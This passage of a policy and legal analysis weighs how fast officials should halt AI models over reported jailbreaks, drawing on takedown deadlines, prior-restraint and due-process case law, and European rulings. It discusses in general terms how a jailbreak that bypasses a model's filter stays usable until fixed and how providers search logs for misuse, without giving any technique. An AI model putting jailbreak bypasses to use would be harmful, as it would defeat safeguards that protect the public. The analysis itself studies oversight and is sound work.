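On a platform as fast as Twitter, shortening a deadline from two days to one avoids very little additional harm. Shortening it from a day to an hour raises the share of harm avoided by 10 to 18 percentage points, but only if the deadline runs from the time of posting. Legal deadlines run from the time the platform receives a complaint or an order. If that happens a day after posting, a one-hour deadline avoids 29 percent of the harm in the climate discussion and a 48-hour deadline avoids 24 percent.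 In the other discussion the figures are 13 and 11 percent.

These estimates come from two political topics, and most of the tweets were lawful opinion. They measure harm by the number of further posts, which suits a rumour or a call to riot but not an intimate image, whose harm lasts much longer.

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the average time from posting to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram and 286 on YouTube. The estimates come from 2024 entries in the EU's public database of removals in which the platform gave illegality as the reason. In the paper's simulation of a network of about 10,000 accounts, removing illegal posts in less than nine hours on average prevented at least 95 percent of their spread. Removing them after an average of one day reduced the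 number of people who saw them by about 60 percent. When the average was more than 46 days, removal made almost no difference to how much illegal material was circulating.

Sixty percent is far more than Schneider and Rizoiu found for the same delay. Part of the gap probably arises because Truong and colleagues' simulation removes posts after random delays that average a day, so nearly a third disappear within nine hours, whereas Schneider and Rizoiu delete every post at exactly 24 hours. Neither result is precise enough to set a deadline, but in both models the first few hours matter most.

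Platforms told regulators that they typically act within 24 hours of a notice, so most of the long delays must occur before anyone reports or detects the post, and a short deadline cannot prevent them. Posts that TikTok removed as terrorist content had been up for eight days on average, even though the EU's one-hour rule was already in force. The database has a serious weakness, though, because platforms attribute more than 99 percent of their removals to their own rules instead of the law, and the study left those removals out.

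Lawful posts lose their audience just as quickly, so restoring them late does almost no good. If a news post has an audience for one day, removing it for a week harms its author about as much as removing it permanently, and restoring a livestream afterwards is pointless. Interviewees told FRA that some platforms keep appeals in a queue for a limited time, such as 48 hours, then close any that nobody has reviewed without restoring the post. One platform employee said that after six months offline "the story is dead, the website is dead, the organisation is dead".

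### When the danger is a flaw in a model

Until the company repairs the filter, a jailbreak prompt that works today will probably work tomorrow. A one-day check that begins in the third week can therefore let through as much harm as one that begins in the first hour. This makes the rule's assumption of steady harm more realistic for jailbreaks than for posts, which tend to lose their audience over time.

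Harm can also grow as more people learn the technique. If the number of attackers doubled every day, the total harm during a three-day check would be seven times the first day's harm, compared with three times if the number stayed the same. Speed then matters more than it does for a post, which usually does most of its harm before an official hears of it.

But h can also be close to zero, because it counts only the harm that the order prevents. If attackers can get the same help from another model, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5, the order prevents none. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks fits the rule well. A technique's gain over existing tools determines how large h is, and how easily people can find and use the technique determines how quickly h grows.

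Some of these questions take little time to answer. Anthropic had compared its model with other public models by the evening of the order. Officials had reason to want their own test, since the company was not neutral, but a government laboratory could have repeated the comparison within about a day.

A company that hosts a model can also search its records for past misuse. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. The model had been public for three days when the order came, so those records should have covered every conversation since its release. If officials suspected that a China-linked group was already using the bypass, they could have asked Anthropic to check. A search might have missed a careful attacker, but a positive result would have raised p considerably and a negative one would have lowered it. Nobody can search this way for attackers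 who run a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines.

Anthropic has since promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and to staff its reporting channels around the clock. If the company keeps these promises, officials will have less to gain from an immediate halt, because some of the harm will stop while they check.

### The cases side by side

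| Case | Who decides | Deadline | Breadth | Evidence needed or given | Known error rate | Time to reversal | Penalty for a wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright notices | Platform, on an owner's notice | "Expeditiously" | One item or link | Sender's good-faith statement | 4.2% of sampled requests aimed at the wrong page; 28.4% doubtful | 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notice | Damages, if the sender knowingly misled |
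| Germany's NetzDG (repealed) | Platform, on a complaint | 24 hours, or usually 7 days if not obvious | One post | A complaint | Unknown | No right of appeal until 2021 | None |
| EU terrorist-content orders | National authority, often police | 1 hour | One web address | Detailed reasons | Unknown; no reversals found by end of 2024 | About 5 days on paper | Order lapses; no fine |
| India's notifications | Court or senior official | 3 hours | One web address | Legal basis and the unlawful act | Unknown | No fixed procedure; monthly review | None specified |
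| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platform, on the depicted person's request | 48 hours | One image and identical copies | Signed good-faith statement | Unknown | No duty to restore | None in the removal section |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | Data protection authority | Immediate | Whole service in Italy | Suspected breaches of data law | One order, apparently untested in court | 4 weeks | None reported |
| Asian blocks on Grok | National governments | About a day | Whole service in one country | Public examples of sexualised images | Three orders, no measured rate | 5 to 22 days | None reported |
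| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | Immediate | Two models, in practice for everyone | Stated risk, no details | One order, no court ruling | 18 days until the controls ended | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | None fixed | One account to a whole system | Finding that a listed incident occurred | No orders yet | A week or more | None |

Only copyright has anything like a measured error rate, and Urban and colleagues measured faulty requests, not wrongful removals. For every other case, p is a guess. The lack of data matters most for official orders, because people tend to assume that officials judge accurately, and nobody has tested whether they do.

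The broadest orders did not require the strongest evidence. Spain had to give detailed reasons to get a single document off Telegram, while Lutnick, according to Gizmodo, only had to assert an "unacceptable risk" that two models would reach military-intelligence users to halt them. The broader orders also lasted longer than a wrongful European removal order should, so c and D were both high in these cases.

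The officials who decide also suffer almost none of the harm from a wrongful order, so they will hardly consider it unless a law makes them. Fining them would probably make them too timid in a real emergency. Requiring them to publish their reasons and let an order expire would put less pressure on them, and they could avoid that pressure by issuing only justified orders.

### How far the comparison with posts holds

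For both posts and models, a lack of reversals is weak evidence that takedown orders were correct, and recipients often do more than an order requires. An appeal after a takedown protects people only if someone rules on it quickly.

The comparison between takedown laws and AI orders is weakest on the number of decisions. Google processes millions of copyright requests a day, so researchers can estimate from a random sample how many are faulty. German police issue a few hundred removal orders a year, few enough for an independent reviewer to read them all. Washington has issued one halt of this kind, and nobody can calculate an error rate from a single case. Governments will therefore have to learn from full investigations of individual halts, as aviation authorities learn from crashes. This will work only if governments release the evidence afterwards, at least to investigators.

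A wrongful halt of a popular model also does much more harm than a wrongful delisting. When Google wrongly delists an article, one publisher loses readers, and the public can often find the same news elsewhere. A wrongful halt affects all the model's users at once, including hospitals and security teams. An error rate of 4 percent may therefore be tolerable for links to suspected pirate sites but not for halts. The difference is reduced because users can often switch to a substitute, as they could in Italy and after the Fable 5 order. A wrongful halt also meets opposition sooner, because everyone notices it within hours, whereas the owner of a delisted page may never find out.

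An order about a post is already about as narrow as it can be, since removing only half of a video would gain little. An order about a model can cover an account, a feature, a group of users or the whole service. Narrowing the order lowers c, just as a faster reversal lowers D. If disabling one feature costs a tenth as much as halting the model, the harm per hour in the 18-day example has to exceed only 0.77 times the cost of a full halt.

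However, officials cannot always issue a narrow order in time. Anthropic's filter for the bypass in Fable 5 took up to two and a half weeks. A cruder filter that sent every request to review code to an older model might have been ready much sooner. It would have annoyed many programmers, but lawyers, students and translators could have kept using Fable 5. Companies could prepare such filters before release for the abilities that worry officials most.

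Removing a post or halting a service doesn't undo harm that has already happened. A post removed by mistake is easier to restore than a service halted by mistake, because the post comes back unchanged, though often to a smaller audience. A halted service can lose customers who have rebuilt their work around a competitor, and it may come back with stricter filters, as Fable 5 did.

Halting a hosted model stops all further harm from it for as long as the halt lasts, because nobody outside the company can restart it, whereas other users can upload a deleted video again within minutes. An order against the developer of an open-weight model prevents so little harm that h is close to zero, however dangerous the model is, because people can keep running copies they have downloaded. The order mainly affects people who were using the developer's own hosted version, who lose access to it.

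## Prior restraint and due process

A court can strike down an order to halt a model if officials used an unlawful procedure, even when the halt would probably prevent more harm than it causes. In the United States, the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to impose a prior restraint, and the Constitution's due-process clauses entitle a company that loses its business to a fair hearing, though sometimes only afterwards. European courts mainly ask whether an order had a clear basis in law and was proportionate to the danger.

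### When the US government may stop a publication

In the 1920s, Minnesota officials used a nuisance law to close *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that had accused them of protecting gangsters. They got a court order against all future issues because of what earlier ones contained. The Supreme Court struck the law down 5–4 in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), but left narrow exceptions. For example, a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships, and the state could act against obscenity and incitement to violence.

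In June 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US policy in Vietnam. The administration lost in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, where the Supreme Court applied a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint. The justices in the majority disagreed about what would overcome it. William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something as grave as the loss of a troopship at sea. Potter Stewart would have accepted proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

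Temporary court orders kept the *New York Times* from continuing its series for about two weeks. Justice William Douglas called even these delays "a flouting of the principles of the First Amendment". The Supreme Court ruled 17 days after the first article appeared. Fable 5 was offline for longer than that without any judge examining the evidence.

The government had more success in 1979, when a federal judge barred the political magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on unclassified sources. The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. The case is probably the nearest precedent for an order against a model that gives weapons instructions, but no appeals court ruled on it.

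### What a censor must do

Maryland once required cinemas to get each film approved by a state board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the board, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out the safeguards such a system needs. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected, and must either approve it or go to court within a brief period that the law specifies. Until the court rules, the state may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision. The court must rule promptly.

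Maryland's board had no time limit. In the one appeal whose length was known, the first judgment took four months and the film was finally cleared after six. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in all three reported cases. The U.S. Supreme Court expected few cinema owners to appeal, because one film is seldom worth a long lawsuit. It praised a New York procedure against obscene books, in which a judge held a hearing one day after both sides had set out their positions and ruled within two days of its end. Three years later, it rejected Chicago's film rules, partly because the city could take 50 to 57 days before going to court.

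### Requests that people dare not refuse

Officials can also suppress material without issuing an order. A Rhode Island commission notified book distributors that certain titles were "objectionable", asked for their cooperation, and mentioned that the attorney general would act if they refused. The distributors withdrew the books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, even though the commission could not ban anything itself, because people do not lightly ignore a veiled threat of prosecution. The justices unanimously reaffirmed this principle in 2024, when they let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it.

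Officials may still persuade, so a court would have to decide whether a particular request carried a threat. The German police referrals to platforms could be challenged under this rule because a removal order could follow. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because officials made their request without any known threat, but only two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

*A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* (McKinney, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes a bipartisan bill that would let people sue officials who coerce AI providers into acting against lawful speech. The bill would also make official communications with providers about users' expression more transparent.

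### Fewer than 400 targets, 1.2 million lawful sites

In 2002 Pennsylvania passed a law requiring internet providers to block child sexual abuse material hosted on other companies' computers. The attorney general needed a court order, but the judge heard only the state's side and had to find only probable cause. Providers then had five days to comply or face fines and prison. To avoid that, they agreed to accept informal notices from the attorney general's agents instead. The agents sent about 470 notices covering some 376 web addresses and went to court only once, against the one provider that had refused to act.

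Providers had no practical way to block a single page. Many blocked the IP address of the server that hosted it, and one server could host thousands of unrelated sites. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal district court found that providers had blocked more than 1,190,000 innocent sites while trying to block fewer than 400 illegal ones. About a dozen notices accounted for all of those innocent sites. The figure is approximate, since some 60,000 of the 331,000 sites listed at one large host had no real content. But it leaves out more than 500,000 sites on a Spanish host that Verizon had blocked.

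Laura Blain's website for a rural community centre shared an IP address with at least 15,574 others. In July 2003 she could not open it, and she took eight days to find out why because nobody notified the owners of blocked sites. Officials had a better method. In more than 70 cases they asked a hosting service to delete the illegal pages, and the service always did so without affecting any other site.

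The district court struck the law down even though the material it targeted has no constitutional protection. The state could not show that the law had reduced child abuse, and the law had suppressed far more lawful speech than necessary. The court also found the procedure inadequate. Taking a book out of circulation requires a hearing with both sides present, not just the probable cause that is enough to arrest a person. No one later checked whether the blocked addresses still held illegal material. By the end of 2003, 45 of the targeted sites no longer existed, and the Center for Democracy and Technology bought a blocked address and used it for a site about the lawsuit.

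Pennsylvania argued that the providers had caused the problem by choosing crude methods. The court rejected this and held that a law burdens speech if companies' reasonable ways of complying with it block lawful material. The Commerce Department could make the same argument about Fable 5, because its letter left Americans free to use the model. It would lose under the Pennsylvania court's reasoning, because Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners, just as AOL could not separate Pennsylvanians from its other customers and blocked sites for all of them worldwide. But one trial court's decision does not bind other judges, who would first have to accept that halting a model restrains speech.

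### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

Defenders of AI companies usually start from *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court gave violent video games the same protection as books. Calvert's *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not* (2026) treats the ruling as a barrier to weaker protection for new technologies. The free-speech group FIRE emphasises in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) how much people now rely on AI to communicate and find information. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum argued that without First Amendment protection, the government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders.

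Users may have a right to receive a chatbot's output even if the chatbot has no rights of its own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. But the government can sometimes override the right to receive information. In 1972 the Court let it refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak.

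The contrary view is that a model is a product or tool, that its output is a calculation no person has chosen to express, and that a dangerous output is a defect, like a faulty brake. The best-known ruling on this question came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long exchanges with one of the company's chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. According to Courthouse News, Judge Anne Conway replied that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

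Conway wrote only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", as Eric Goldman's blog notes, although Courthouse News took her ruling to mean that it is not speech. According to MTSU, she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", which is in tension with her doubt that the output is speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* adds that she treated the app as a product for some of the claims without holding that it is one. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeals court could rule.

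Nobody appears to have settled the question since. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-made election videos, but that case was about people who publish such videos. xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law on nudify technology could bring a more direct answer.

Calling a model a tool would not remove all First Amendment protection, because people use tools to speak. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The government's reason for acting also matters. In 1986 the Court let New York close an adult bookshop that customers used for prostitution, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. In January 2025 it upheld a law that would shut TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, because Congress could act on its concern about the data the app collected. The justices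 assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and judges may well do the same with AI. However, TikTok had nine months' warning, and the courts ruled before the law took effect.

| View of a model's answers | Output order | Deployment halt |
|---|---|---|
| The company's speech | Prior restraint, unless the output is unlawful and a court has promptly reviewed the order | Prior restraint, if officials object to what the model tells people |
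| Information that users have a right to receive | Lawful only if the filter blocks few harmless answers | Hard to justify, because users lose every lawful answer as well |
| The output of a product | Comparable to a safety standard | Comparable to a recall, with a hearing before or soon after |

An order to stop Grok from undressing real people would have a fair chance of being upheld under any of these views if a judge reviewed it quickly. Several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. But those laws punish people after the fact, so the rulings do not settle whether officials may demand a filter that also blocks lawful pictures.

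Which view prevails for a halt could depend on the facts. Stopping a model because its agents are breaking into other companies' computers resembles closing the bookshop, but stopping one because it explains software flaws to users, which was the government's complaint about Fable 5, is closer to restraining speech.

### When a hearing can wait

If a court treats a model as a product, the company's main protection is due process, which is weaker than the rule against prior restraint. In 1908 the Supreme Court considered Chicago's attempt to seize 47 barrels of poultry that inspectors believed had gone bad. It held that the city could seize and destroy such food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards if the food turned out to be sound.

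Modern courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who lost his disability benefits before he got a hearing. Judges weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest in acting without them. For an order halting an AI model, these factors roughly correspond to the losses from a wrongful halt, the chance that a check would catch the mistake, and the harm that would occur during the check. Eldridge lost even though a final decision could take more than a year, partly because someone who won would receive back pay. If officials wrongly halted a company's model, the company would probably get nothing for its lost sales.

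When the government acts before holding a hearing, the hearing must come soon afterwards. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days in 1976 after one of his horses tested positive for a stimulant. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but ruled in 1979 that the state owed him a prompt hearing, since he could have served the whole penalty before officials had to prove their case.

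These rights still apply when the government cites national security. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a Chinese-owned company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the president ordered it to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic included no such detail about the alleged flaw.

A model's users have a weaker due process claim. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew their home's certification, even though they might have to move, because the decision harmed them only indirectly. Hospitals and programmers who lose access to a model would probably have no right to a hearing either. They would have a stronger argument based on their right to receive information, which is one reason the speech question matters.

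### How aircraft, food and drug orders work

US regulators already halt dangerous products at short notice, usually under laws that fix the timetable for review. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) immediately suspends an airline's certificate, the airline has 48 hours to challenge the claim of an emergency before the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency. The board has five days to decide. If it finds no emergency, the airline can keep flying during its appeal, which the board must finish within 60 days. The AI Kill Switch Act sets the same 48-hour and five-day deadlines, but leaves the decision to the Secretary who issued the order.

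The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can detain suspect food for up to 30 days. If the owner appeals, the agency must offer a hearing and decide within five days, or the detention lapses. But under the Kill Switch bill, a company's model would stay offline if the official did not respond. The FDA can also order a recall, but normally only after giving the company a chance to recall the product itself. It must offer a hearing within two days of the order.

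Suspending a drug is a closer parallel to taking down a widely used model, because patients depend on the product. The health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that is an "imminent hazard", but must then offer an expedited hearing. The power seems to have been used only once, in 1977 against the diabetes drug phenformin, and doctors got about 90 days to move patients to other treatments.

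Emergency orders have also come too late. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash, when many other countries had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months. But investigators had wreckage and flight data to examine, whereas the evidence against a model can be a single prompt in a secret file.

### Collateral blocking in the European human-rights court

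Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, and covers the means people use to do so. It therefore matters less in Europe whether a chatbot is itself a speaker. A government may restrict this freedom only under a clear law, for a legitimate purpose, and no more than necessary.

Ahmet Yıldırım, a Turkish doctoral student, kept his academic work on Google Sites, a free hosting service. In 2009 a Turkish court wanted to block a different site there, which allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The telecoms authority said it could do so only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that this had violated Yıldırım's rights. It held that the European Convention on Human Rights does not always forbid prior restraints, but that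 they need a strict legal framework and effective review by a court. The Turkish judges had not considered whether a narrower measure would work.

Vladimir Kharitonov ran a Russian website about electronic publishing. In 2012 the authorities blocked its IP address because another site there hosted cannabis-themed folk tales, much as Pennsylvania's notices had cut off the community centre. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him in 2020 because Russian law gave no basis for blocking a lawful site and he had no effective way to challenge the block. In a 2015 case about Turkey's block on YouTube, the court had also accepted that regular users could complain, unlike American nursing-home residents.

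These rulings would give users of a halted AI service only limited help. Turkish and Russian law did not authorise such broad blocking, so the court could rule against it without deciding whether a clear law permitting a broad halt would be proportionate. The EU's AI Act expressly lets the Commission withdraw a model, so the harder question would be whether the Commission could have restricted one function instead. A block on all of Grok because of its picture tool would be difficult to defend in Europe if the tool could be switched off separately.

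### A secret letter, a late appeal and an order that expires

A secret letter with immediate effect and no end date is the weakest design for an order halting a hosted model over a reported jailbreak. If the model's answers are speech, the letter fails every part of the *Freedman* test, because no court is involved, nothing limits the delay, and the company has to persuade the government. If the model is only a product, acting that quickly may be lawful, but withholding the reasons probably is not. A European court would also doubt that a secret rule counts as clear law. But judges hesitate to lift a restriction while the government says national security is at stake. The 2018 export law also bars most ordinary challenges to decisions made under it, leaving mainly constitutional claims and the argument that officials exceeded their powers.

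An order that stays in force during a later appeal, as under the Kill Switch bill, is more likely to survive a legal challenge if courts treat the model as a product rather than as speech. Courts have long accepted such orders for food, provided the review is prompt. Applied to speech, they have the same flaw as Maryland's film law, which kept a ban in place until the courts had ruled, with no time limit. European judges are divided. France's Constitutional Council rejected the Avia law partly because its orders stayed in force during an appeal, but the Conseil d'État later accepted the EU's one-hour orders with review afterwards. A company may also be unable to raise its users' rights in court, as X found in Karnataka.

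The safest design is a short order that expires unless a court extends it. Similarly, in an emergency, a US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for no more than 14 days, with one extension of the same length. An agency could get a few days to test the jailbreak, then have to show a judge its evidence, in private if necessary. If it did nothing, the order would lapse and the model would be available again. The time limit also has to be short. The Supreme Court found 50 days too long for Chicago's film censors, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days before full court review.

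Even a short halt is open to challenge under *Freedman*, which lets officials preserve the existing situation but not change it. Briefly delaying an unshown film or an unreleased model preserves the situation. Halting a model that the public is already using changes it, so officials should need stronger evidence. Speech law and practical considerations therefore both favor acting before release.

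### Why short orders escape review

US federal courts decide only live disputes. Once an order ends, a challenge to it usually becomes *moot*, and the court dismisses the case without ruling on the order. The controls on Fable 5 ended a week after Legion LegalTech sued, before any judge had ruled. Had the order lasted three days, Legion might not have had time to sue. Short orders do less damage, but they make it easier for an agency to repeat an unlawful practice.

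The government can also end a case it might lose. It dropped its case against *The Progressive*. In 1997 a federal judge held that export licensing for encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and the government loosened its rules before the appeals court made a final ruling. As a result, no binding precedent barred the Commerce Department from using export controls on software in this way.

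Courts can still rule on an expired order if such orders always expire too soon to be litigated and the same party is likely to face another. In 1976 the Supreme Court did this for a Nebraska judge's order that had barred the press from reporting details of a murder case. If the government withdraws an order, it must show that it will not return to the practice before the lawsuit can be dismissed as moot. In 2024 the Court held that taking a man off the no-fly list was not enough to end his lawsuit. Kessler's warning to other AI developers would help a company argue that another letter is likely. A customer would find this harder to argue, because it would have to show that the next order would probably affect a model it uses.

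A claim for damages normally keeps a case from becoming moot after an order ends, but people can seldom win damages from the federal government for a constitutional violation. Congress could solve this by requiring a court to rule on every emergency order within a fixed time, even if the order has already lapsed, and to publish as much of the ruling as security allows. Officials considering a later order to halt a model would then know whether the previous one had been lawful.
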